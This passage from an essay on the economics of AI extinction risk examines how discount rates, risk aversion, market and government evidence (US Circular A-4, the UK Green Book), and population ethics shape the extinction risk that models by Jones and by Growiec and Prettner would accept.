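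Drupp and colleagues carried out that survey in 2014. They identified 627 potential experts, mostly through papers on social discounting in leading economics journals, and 197 replied, 185 of them with numbers. They asked each expert about long-run growth, ρ, γ and the risk-free interest rate, and separately which discount rate the expert would recommend for public projects that affect later generations. The experts also divided 100 points between justice towards future generations and forecasts of market returns to show how much each should matter. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. Of the 46 they found, 29 replied, but only 15 gave numbers, so the philosophers' figures below rest on 10 to 14 answers each.

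| | Economists: mean | Economists: median | Philosophers: mean | Philosophers: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2.27% | 2.4% |
| ρ | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| γ | 1.35 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Weight on justice | 61.5% | 70% | 78.5% | 80% |

More than three quarters of the economists and all but one of the philosophers would accept a rate of 2 percent. Few economists belonged wholly to either school, and 80 percent wanted both justice and market returns to count. Those who relied only on market returns tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied only on justice. The economists disagreed most about ρ. The most common answer was zero, but some answers were as high as 8 percent, and Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the UN climate panel's claim of a "broad consensus" for a value at or near zero. Published climate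 models seem to use higher values of ρ than either group favored. *Meta-emulation* (2025) estimates that using the economists' values would raise the median estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon by $21, and using the philosophers' values would raise it by $56.

Gollier and colleagues surveyed professional economists more recently and found an average rate for climate damage of 2.28 percent, almost the same as before. Three quarters of the economists thought the rate should depend on how risky a project is. Those who preferred a single rate disagreed about whether to base it on the cost of capital, the government's borrowing cost or the Ramsey formula.

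Philosophers and economists agree on a discount rate of about 2 percent, but their answers have very different implications for AI risk. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median answers into a climate model, the philosophers' lower ρ and higher γ offset each other, and the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was similar for the two groups, at $219 and $227. Jones's one-time gamble does not combine the two parameters in that way. With a constant population and annual growth of 10 percent with AI and 2 percent without it, the acceptable extinction risk is about 62 percent using the economists' medians and about 4 percent using the philosophers'. Nearly all of this gap comes from raising γ from 1 to 1.25, which puts a ceiling on utility.

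The experts' reasons for a positive ρ also create problems in AI models. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, a longer version of the philosophers' study by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports that the most common reason in both groups was the chance that future society will not exist. One economist suggested "0.2% or so" to account for this chance. An AI model already multiplies welfare by the probability of survival, so a modeller who takes ρ from such answers may count the same danger twice. Only dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids, still belong in the discount rate. One philosopher defended a positive ρ by arguing that we may favour those "nearer and dearer to us", but thought this preference should fade to nothing over a few generations. The AI models instead keep ρ constant.

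### What discounting does in the AI models

ρ cancels out of Jones's simple model, but it matters in the one-time gamble, where Jones discounts future utility at ρ − b + m. Here b is the birth rate, which a later section takes up, and m is the death rate. Jones compares the baseline of ρ − b = 1 percent with a much more patient planner, for whom it is −0.45 percent. The table shows the highest acceptable extinction risk, δ*, when AI makes consumption infinite at once.

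| γ | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% | ρ − b = 1%, AI halves the death rate | ρ − b = −0.45%, AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, patience makes the planner more cautious. For γ above 1, Jones's threshold is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ−b+m))

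where v is today's value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. At γ = 2, the baseline's one in fourteen is one seventh times one half. When total discounting falls from 2 to 0.55 percent, the second fraction drops to about one fifth, because a patient planner does not much mind waiting for ordinary growth. As discounting approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

If AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, patience has the opposite effect. The patient planner's total discount rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth eleven times as much. That alone justifies a risk of ten in eleven, or 91 percent. Jones chose −0.45 percent to keep the sums finite, and at −0.5 percent the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. The result also assumes that the birth rate stays fixed while people live longer, so the population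 grows faster forever. Jones argues that this assumption is not essential. In his example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very large but 41 percentage points lower than under the earlier assumptions.

Growiec and Prettner vary ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent. Their planner compares 1.75 percent growth without AI against much faster growth after an AI takes over the economy. The results below assume 30 percent growth after the takeover.

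| | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, γ = 1 | 267 years | 85 years | 42 years | 30 years |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, γ = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, γ = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, γ = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
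| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, γ = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

If extinction is certain, a more patient planner always requires that it come later. If the risk is immediate, the effect of patience depends on γ. At γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so a more patient planner sees more to gain from centuries of fast growth and accepts more risk. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the general pattern, but in most of their figures for γ = 1.5 and 2, more patience lowers the acceptable risk, as it does in Jones's. One sentence in their paper misstates the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent as 0.0028 percent instead of 0.28 percent. At γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so the planner cannot compare the two.

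Their planner would also give up a lot of consumption for safety, and how much depends heavily on ρ if the danger is distant. With γ = 1, the planner would give up 92 percent of consumption every year at ρ = 3 percent, but only 27 percent at ρ = 5 percent, to avert certain extinction a century after the takeover.

The very low acceptable risks at γ = 1.5 and 2 result more from another input, the minimum level of consumption at which Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. If we use Jones's six and change nothing else, the acceptable risk at ρ = 3 percent rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Lowering ρ to 0.2 percent then reduces it to about 4 percent.

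Growiec and Prettner call a ρ of 3 percent "reasonable". In a footnote they list what it may reflect, including short-sightedness, bounded rationality, fear of death and a preference for fairness between generations. A planner might want to respect the preference for fairness and correct for short-sightedness, but cannot do both with a single number.

In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh shows what a constant discount rate implies over several centuries. Leigh accepts rates of 3 to 5 percent for income and consumption, but points out that if lives were discounted at 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Five percent is the top of Growiec and Prettner's range for ρ. At their 3 percent, one person living 500 years ago would count for about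 3 million people now, and even at 1 percent for about 150. A defender of discounting could reply that today's planner discounts only future lives and has no reason to rank the dead. But at 5 percent, one life today also outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years. A planner could avoid this by letting ρ fall towards zero, as the philosopher in the survey proposed, but would then have to decide how many generations to favour and by how much.

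## Can market behaviour tell us how to value extinction?

Many of the numbers in these models come from choices people made for themselves. Jones bases the value of a year of life on what people accept in return for taking small risks of death, and Growiec and Prettner take their range for γ from studies of how people work and save. Better data could make these estimates more accurate, but the planner uses them to decide what risks to impose on everyone, and people may reasonably choose one thing for themselves and want another for society.

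### Buyers and citizens

In the 1960s the economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin argued that private saving can understate how much people want society to do for later generations. Sen called this the isolation paradox. Suppose someone can give up $1 today and invest it at 4 percent, so that strangers receive $4 in 35 years. This person cares about strangers, present or future, a tenth as much as about themselves. The $4 is then worth 40 cents to them, so they keep the dollar. Suppose instead that 100 such people vote on a law that makes each of them save $1. To each voter, the law costs their own $1 plus a tenth of the $99 the others save, or $10.90, while the $400 for future strangers is worth $40. All 100 vote for the law, although each would still prefer to be exempt.

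An economist who looked only at these people's savings would conclude that they demand a tenfold return over 35 years, or 6.8 percent a year. As voters they would accept 0.25 percent a year, even though they care about future people just as much in both cases. The two rates would be the same if the money went to each saver's own child and the saver cared about that child as much as about themselves. Protection against extinction can't be limited to one's own family, since nearly all the benefit of one person's contribution goes to strangers.

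Marglin also considered a more radical possibility, that people have different preferences as citizens than as buyers. Someone might fly abroad every summer and still vote for a tax on flying. An economist who treats buying the ticket as better evidence than the vote needs a reason beyond the choices themselves.

The same problem arises with AI companies. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones calls the race between AI labs a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change little. A lab's decision to race therefore doesn't show that its leaders find the risk acceptable, and they might welcome a law that slowed all the labs down.

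### Whose choices set the price

People who do not yet exist cannot lend, borrow or bargain over wages, so they affect today's prices only if living people care about them. This is a serious objection to using a market rate for decisions about the distant future. It also applies to Marglin's citizens, because future people cannot vote either.

Living people affect prices in proportion to their money. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half the American ones, in line with GDP per person. A planner who added up these values would treat a European death as about half as bad as an American one, because Europeans have less to spend on safety. Jones avoids the problem by modelling one average American, but this leaves out most of the people extinction would kill.

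The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) writes in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that "a market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement." Wolfers was discussing how to share the gains from AI, which an unregulated market would give mostly to the owners of scarce inputs. But part of the point also applies to valuing lives and discounting the future. If wealth were distributed differently, interest rates and the extra pay for dangerous work would probably change, even if nobody's moral views did.

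Growiec and Prettner raise a similar concern about power. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and think these people are probably unusually willing to take existential risks. They suggest that setting γ at 1 or below would partly account for this willingness. That may help predict what will happen, but it is a strange way to describe a benevolent planner, because we can't use a planner who shares the decision makers' appetite for risk to judge whether they are taking too much of it.

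### From one person's death to everyone's

A worker who accepts higher pay for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death can expect family and friends to live on, and perhaps to inherit the money. The wage may show how the worker feels about dying in a world that continues, but not how bad the worker would consider the end of that world. Some people would consider extinction far worse than the deaths it involves, while others might consider it less bad because nobody would be left to grieve. Even the evidence on small risks is disputed. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, challenges the studies that find higher pay for dangerous jobs.

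Growiec and Prettner think that people may accept their own death more readily than humanity's, partly for evolutionary reasons, because a family can survive one member's death through children but can't survive human extinction. They argue that any extra aversion to extinction would add to ρ, for which they already test a range of values. This argument works for a danger that recurs every year, since exaggerating a yearly risk has the same effect as discounting more. For a single immediate risk, however, raising ρ to reflect a greater aversion to extinction can have the opposite of the intended effect. In their results for γ = 1.5, a higher ρ tends to increase the risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept.

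They are more cautious about γ, warning that their formula assumes an individual's willingness to shift consumption over time "also governs humanity's willingness to accept existential risk". They see no obvious reason why the two should be linked, call the subject "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat the results with caution. Moving γ from 1 to 1.5 cuts their acceptable risk of immediate extinction more than a hundredfold. A person's reluctance to spend more this year and less next year is weak evidence for a difference that large.

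### What governments spend on rare disasters

Public spending might be better evidence than wages, because governments choose on behalf of everyone. Chevalier examines US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also cause extinction. NASA tracks dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 it deflected a harmless one as a test. Chevalier estimates that an asteroid has a 2.4-in-a-million chance of devastating the country each year, and guesses that this work has halved the risk. Over ten years, that removes a risk of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At a cost of about $3 billion, this comes to roughly $750,000 per life.

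The economist Joshua Gans, reporting on the conference where Jones presented the work on safety spending, contrasts this figure with the usual $10 million. Chevalier compares it with $7.5 million, a benchmark taken from Jones. Cutting the value of life in Jones's simple model to a tenth lowers v from 6 to 0.6. The planner then accepts a 61 percent risk of extinction instead of 33 percent at γ = 1, and 18 percent instead of 4 percent at γ = 2.

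The $750,000 is a rough estimate. About two fifths of the 2.4-in-a-million risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, yet the calculation counts each of these as killing all 340 million Americans. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. But an asteroid large enough to end civilisation would kill people everywhere, and counting all 8 billion lowers the figure to about $50,000. The budget does not show whether Congress meant to protect Americans or everyone, so an economist has to decide whose lives count before calculating the value of each. Chevalier also assumes that further spending would reduce the risk as cheaply as past spending did. If further reductions would cost more, the implied value of a life is higher.

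The response to Covid, which Jones uses to argue for large spending on AI safety, also implies a low value. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. At today's GDP of about $86,000 per person, that is $3,440 each, or $1.1 million per life if the measures removed the whole risk and $3.4 million if they removed only a third of it. Both figures are well below $10 million.

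Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending on asteroids. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Countries may also rely on one another to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. This would be the isolation paradox among governments. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. A planner who wants to respect people's values should place a lower value on preventing extinction if the first explanation is right, but not if people are misjudging probabilities or countries are free-riding. The spending figures are compatible with all three. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent opposed it. This makes indifference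 less likely, although respondents did not have to pay for the defence they supported.

### What interest rates already contain

Using interest rates to value extinction is circular, because the rates partly depend on what investors expect from AI. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, either rapid growth or a risk of extinction pushes real interest rates up. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If we add a yearly extinction risk δ to the Ramsey formula, the market rate becomes approximately

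r = ρ + δ + γg

Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction, so r is 3 percent. If r then rises to 4 percent, investors may expect 3 percent growth, fear a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, or have become more impatient. A modeller who attributed the rise to impatience would raise ρ to 2 percent, so that an endless stream of wellbeing would count as much as 50 undiscounted years instead of 100. If investors in fact feared extinction, the modeller would have misread their fear as impatience and halved the value the planner places on humanity's survival.

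Economists disagree about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. In the blog post behind their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that transformative AI was probably far off or that markets were badly underestimating it. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, cite a 2026 version of that paper, which adds that uncertainty about future consumption can lower rates by making people save as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi also studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

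In a standard model with γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because γ is 2, so converting between them requires choosing γ first. Other explanations involve inequality. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes an abstract describing a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Unlike the standard model, this one allows for differences between households. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI could enrich people who own risky assets while leaving the buyers of safe bonds with worse prospects.

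A modeller could avoid most of this by using interest rates from before anyone took AI seriously, but no interest rate can show how bad extinction would be. A bond is worthless to its owner if everyone is dead, so investors who fear extinction will pay less for it. How much less depends on how likely they think extinction is, not on how bad they think it would be. Two investors who agree on all the probabilities would pay the same price for the same bond, even if one regards extinction as no worse than the deaths involved and the other regards it as a thousand times worse. These investors might still disagree sharply about a law to make AI safer.

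### Respecting preferences without relying on prices

An economist who sets market evidence aside must still choose the parameters, and may substitute personal moral views. That would replace the choices of millions of people with those of a small and unrepresentative profession. Wolfers says that a PhD in economics brings no extra authority in ethics: "I get a vote, and you get a vote." This is a good reason to distrust experts who impose their own values, but it is also a reason to distrust prices, since richer people have more influence over them.

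Shulman and Thornley give a democratic defence of using people's actual preferences. They reject basing government policy on the argument that protecting the very long-run future justifies extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI even when future generations are given no weight. That may be enough to decide whether to spend more on safety, because concern for the unborn would only strengthen the case. It is less helpful for deciding how much extinction risk to accept in return for growth, where even a planner who uses the official $10 million gets very different answers depending on γ.

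Consistency with other public spending is another reason to use the official figure. If a government will pay $10 million to prevent a death on the roads but only $750,000 to prevent one from an asteroid, it could save about 13 lives instead of one by moving $10 million from roads to asteroid defence. This is a strong argument for valuing deaths equally whatever their cause. It doesn't establish the right value, since a government that used $750,000 for everything would be just as consistent. It also doesn't settle whether extinction is worse than the deaths it would cause.

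## Can government guidance settle the choices?

Economists who would rather not impose their own values often borrow official ones. Jones takes the $10 million value of life from US agencies. Unlike a professor, a government has some authority to choose for the public, and readers can compare the result with decisions about road barriers or air pollution that rest on the same figure. But agencies chose these numbers for other purposes, with their own assumptions about risk, nationality and the unborn, and a modeller who uses the numbers also adopts those assumptions.

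### The American rates

US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version asks them to discount future costs and benefits at two rates, 3 percent and 7 percent. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3 percent rate represents society's time preference and the 7 percent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $50,000 today at 3 percent and about $900 at 7 percent.

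In November 2023 OMB replaced both rates with 2 percent, which makes the same benefits worth $135,000. Much of this was routine updating, and Bergeson and Hutton, writing for a law firm, describe the method as almost identical to the one from 2003, with newer data. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB first proposed 1.7 percent and settled on 2 percent after a public comment period. The new version also let agencies give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poor people, which amounts to using a positive γ between people alive today. Analysts who add up dollars without weights are in effect setting that γ to zero, but they don't have to state it.

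According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new circular would cover the last remaining category of rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that this conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, but excluded regulatory analysis, so the 2003 rates still appear to apply there in late 2026. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

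Between November 2023 and January 2025, the value of benefits to people in 2125 under the official rules fell by 63 percent at one of the reinstated rates and by more than 99 percent at the other, although nothing about those people had changed. The move from 3 to 2 percent was technical in the sense that OMB had re-estimated a market rate, while the move back was a political decision. But OMB inferred the 2 percent rate from what living savers earn on government bonds, and using their returns to value benefits to future people was itself a moral choice, so the rate doesn't establish what we owe to those people.

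### What the British rate contains

UK government departments must follow the Treasury's Green Book when they propose significant public spending. Until October 2026 its standard discount rate was 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance from February of that year, builds this rate from the Ramsey formula with one extra term, L. In the symbols used here,

r = ρ + L + γg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

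L is an allowance for "catastrophic risk". The Treasury says it covers unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters. It also includes a small premium because public projects tend to pay off when people are already doing well. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) write that the guidance assumed L to contain existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities".

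Someone building an AI model could easily import L into it by accident. The Treasury used ρ for the sum of pure time preference and L, which comes to 1.5 percent. It also discounted effects on health and life at that rate, leaving out γg. A modeller studying extinction would sensibly look for a rate of that kind, but L makes up two thirds of this one.

Suppose that AI carries a yearly extinction risk δ of 1 percent and that ρ is 0.5 percent. A year of wellbeing t years from now then has the weight

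e^(−ρt) · e^(−δt) = e^(−(ρ+δ)t)

and an endless stream of such years counts as much as 1/(ρ+δ), or 67, undiscounted years. Without the danger it would count as much as 1/ρ, or 200, so making AI safe is worth 133 years. If the modeller uses the official 1.5 percent in place of ρ, the weight becomes

e^(−(ρ+L+δ)t)

The stream is now worth 40 years with the danger and 67 without it, so making AI safe is worth only 27 years, a fifth of the correct figure. The planner undervalues safety because L still discounts the future for the danger after it is gone.

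The true error depends on how much of L represents the risk of extinction by AI. That risk can hardly make up all of L, since a 1 percent yearly risk would give humanity a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century, and Stern assumed only 0.1 percent a year. Dangers unrelated to AI belong in the discount rate, but nobody knows how much of L they account for.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The standard rate is now 3 percent, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Freeman and Groom had proposed the 3 percent rate, made up of a 2 percent risk-free rate and an L of 1 percent. They kept the old value of L but now justified it as a premium for the risk that a typical project shares with the rest of the economy. On that reading,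 a modeller who borrows the 3 percent rate no longer counts extinction twice, but does discount benefits for tending to arrive when the economy is doing well.

Freeman and Groom would reverse this premium for projects that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, and discount them at 1.5 percent. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years would then be worth about $640,000 today instead of $410,000. The argument for the lower rate is that money is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. Although AI safety looks like a natural candidate for that rate, the argument does not apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors.

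The review also shows that the evidence only loosely constrains γ. Differences in γ that scarcely matter for a bypass greatly change the extinction risk that the planner accepts in Jones's simple model. The Green Book had used a γ of 1 for discounting, which leads the planner to accept a 33 percent risk, and 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people, which lowers the accepted risk to 11 percent. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes, partly "for simplicity", and the planner then accepts 13 percent.

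For ρ, they give the plausible values as "0 or 0.5%". These are two moral positions, not the ends of a margin of error. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the review that any value above zero is "difficult to justify morally". Under the February guidance, analysts were to repeat the calculation with ρ at zero for projects lasting more than 50 years. The guidance cited Stern's ethical argument for this test. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the test so that each project has a single figure, and publishing the undiscounted benefits over time so that people can discuss fairness separately. Officials would get a clearer answer but would no longer see how much it depends on ρ.

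### Whose lives, and at what price

US agencies generally apply the same value of a statistical life to rich and poor Americans, although richer people pay more to avoid risk. Most people would probably agree with this, but it is a decision to put equality ahead of the evidence on what people pay.

Using the same dollar value of life for everyone also has an odd effect in Jones's model, where the planner switches the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, which is more than 60 years of consumption for someone who consumes $4,000 a year. A planner acting for this person would therefore never switch the AI on, yet Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people for the same growth. If the value of life were proportional to income instead, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption for everybody (v = 6).

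The uniform value of life and the income weights are also a problem in combination. Each official rule is defensible alone, but together they favour the poor more than either was meant to. At a γ of 1.25, a dollar counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. An analyst who applied this weight to a uniform value of life would treat the poorer person's death as 2.4 times as bad as the richer person's. With values proportional to income, the ratio would be about 1.2.

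Whether people in other countries count matters even more. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point prevents 3.4 million expected deaths among Americans, worth $34 trillion at $10 million each. If everyone on Earth counts equally, it prevents 80 million, worth $800 trillion. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version explained when agencies could consider global effects. Revoking that version therefore also narrowed the group of people who count. Who counts greatly affects how much one country should spend on a danger that threatens every country, although it makes no difference in Jones's simple model, where the number of people cancels out.

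The official value of life covers deaths but not births that never happen. Regulators seldom need a value for those births, because measures such as car safety rules have little effect on whether there will be a next generation. In a model of extinction, leaving them out sets their value at zero. Jones at least makes the zero explicit and also tries an alternative. The 2025 baseline implies that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on AI safety. Counting future people equal in number to the present population raises this to 29.5 percent.

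### Catastrophe spending by the official rules

Shulman and Thornley make the omission of future people a strength of their argument. They apply the official method unchanged, estimating how far a programme would reduce the chance of catastrophe, multiplying by the population to get the expected number of deaths prevented, and valuing each at the figure regulators already use. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 340,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million each, preventing them would be worth $3.4 trillion. Any programme that achieved this for less would pass the same cost-benefit test as a road barrier, whatever the minister in charge thinks about duties to future people.

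Shulman and Thornley accept that their argument has limits. Official cost-benefit analysis supports spending only until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety for living citizens, whereas someone who cared about all future generations would keep spending well past that point. Some measures fail the test altogether, such as a refuge in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would protect hardly anyone now alive, even if humanity's future depended on it. Shulman and Thornley think governments could still spend modest amounts on such measures, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term prospects.

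The official value of life also isn't enough to determine spending when the sums are large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the $85,000 or so that Jones gives for yearly GDP per person. Jones spreads the cost over a decade. An approximation that keeps the value of a dollar at today's level then gives spending of 40 percent of GDP a year, which Jones dismisses as too large for the approximation to hold. The full model gives the 15.8 percent mentioned above, because losing each further dollar matters more as people consume less. How much more depends on γ, which Jones sets at 2 and which the official value of life doesn't determine.

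### An accountable process, for smaller decisions

The best defence of official numbers is that governments subject them to scrutiny that an economist who picks ρ alone does not face before publishing. In 2023 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that oversees regulation, published a detailed reply to the public and the peer reviewers. Freeman and Groom surveyed interested groups and consulted academic panels, and ministers then decided which of their recommendations to accept.

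Government guidance gives the numbers some authority, but it doesn't make them measurements. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* call for choosing parameters by "both evidence and normative reasoning". They also discuss the old worry about "Government House" utilitarianism, in which an elite runs a country on principles that the public may not share. To address it, they draw on Dasgupta and propose examining the ethical basis of each parameter together with the evidence and the practical consequences, much as Rawls proposed for moral principles. This method is reasonable, but a modeller who uses the resulting parameters is still making a moral choice.

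Accountable processes can also disagree. In the United States, expert review and public comment led to a discount rate of 2 percent, and an elected president brought back 3 and 7 percent. Someone who defers to the government has to decide which process has more authority. Both are accountable to the living citizens of one country, while an AI that caused extinction would also kill everyone else.

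A more basic difficulty is that the annexes describe the Green Book's formula as valuing marginal changes, meaning changes small enough to leave the expected path of the economy roughly unchanged. A new hospital is marginal in this sense, but an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent or kills everyone is not. The Treasury had itself listed "ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change" among the Green Book's problems, according to its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*. For transformational projects, which "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself", and for effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend setting the standard rates aside and carrying out an "explicit welfare analysis". An AI modeller who followed that advice would have to write down a social welfare function and choose γ, ρ and whose lives to count.

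## How do the models count people not yet born?

Anyone who writes a social welfare function has to decide whether having more people makes a world better. The main theories in population ethics, the field that studies this question, disagree about a simple example. Ten people are alive today and can use an AI that would make them richer but prevent any later generations. In the short future, they use the AI, and each has a lifetime wellbeing of 10. In the long future, they don't use it, and each has a lifetime wellbeing of 9. After they die, ten more people live in a harsher world, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 4.

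| View | Method | Short future | Long future | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | add up all wellbeing | 100 | 130 | long |
| Average | divide the total by the number of people who ever live | 10 | 6.5 | short |
| Critical-level, with the level at 5 | subtract 5 from each life, then add up | 50 | 30 | short |
| Person-affecting | add up the wellbeing of people alive today | 100 | 90 | short |

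On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level. If that level were below 3 instead of 5, this view would also favour the long future. The person-affecting view favours the short future because the ten people who never exist there lose nothing. Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury contrasts making people happy with "merely making happy people". If today's ten people had a wellbeing of 10.5 in the long future instead of 9, the person-affecting view would favour that future, but the average and critical-level views would still favour the short one.

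### Births in the discount rate

Jones's 2024 model of the one-time gamble takes the total view. Most climate models do the same, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Population — Is Less More?* In Jones's model the view shows up as a birth rate inside the discount rate. Suppose a share m of the population dies each year and births add a share b, so that after t years there are N₀e^((b−m)t) people. If each has utility u, and the planner discounts wellbeing at ρ, that year adds

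N₀ · u · e^(−(ρ−b+m)t)

to the total. A planner who counts only people alive today leaves out b, because only a share e^(−mt) of them survive to year t. The discount rate is then ρ + m.

Jones's baseline is consistent with a time preference rate (ρ) of 2 percent and birth and death rates (b and m) of 1 percent each. With these values, the total view discounts at 2 percent and the person-affecting view at 3 percent, so a constant stream of utility is worth 50 years of that utility under the total view and 33 under the person-affecting view. In the gamble on infinite consumption at γ = 2, leaving out the unborn raises the acceptable extinction risk only from 7.1 to 8.6 percent. The difference is small because a ρ of 2 percent already removes most of the weight on later generations.

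*The Paradox of Doom* derives a similar rate without pure time preference. Its rate equals the death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate. In both formulas a birth exactly cancels a death. A planner on the total view would not mind if an AI killed 1 percent of people every year, provided it also caused enough births to replace them with equally happy people. Most of us think something has gone badly wrong in that world, even if the total is unchanged.

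### One rate, two moral theories

Growiec and Prettner write a more general welfare function, partly to show how many different goals an AI that had taken over might pursue in humanity's name:

W = ∫ N(t)^ν · e^(−ρt) · u([Σᵢ cᵢ(t)^μ]^(1/μ)) · S(t) dt

N(t) is the population, cᵢ(t) is what person i consumes, and S(t) is the probability that humanity has survived until t. The exponent ν sets how much population size matters. At ν = 1, a population twice as large counts twice as much, which is the total view. At ν = 0, the factor N(t)^ν is always 1, and Growiec and Prettner treat this as the average view.

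If the population grows at a steady rate n, then N(t)^ν equals N₀^ν·e^(νnt), and multiplying by e^(−ρt) gives a discount rate of ρ − νn. Growiec and Prettner therefore leave population out of their simulations and say that the discount rate can represent either view. With 1 percent population growth, a discount rate of 2 percent could belong to a planner who holds the average view with a ρ of 2 percent or one who holds the total view with a ρ of 3 percent. These planners disagree about whether extra people make the world better and about how much later wellbeing counts, yet they give the same advice. Growiec and Prettner call 3 percent a reasonable discount rate for the total view, which implies a ρ of 4 percent if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

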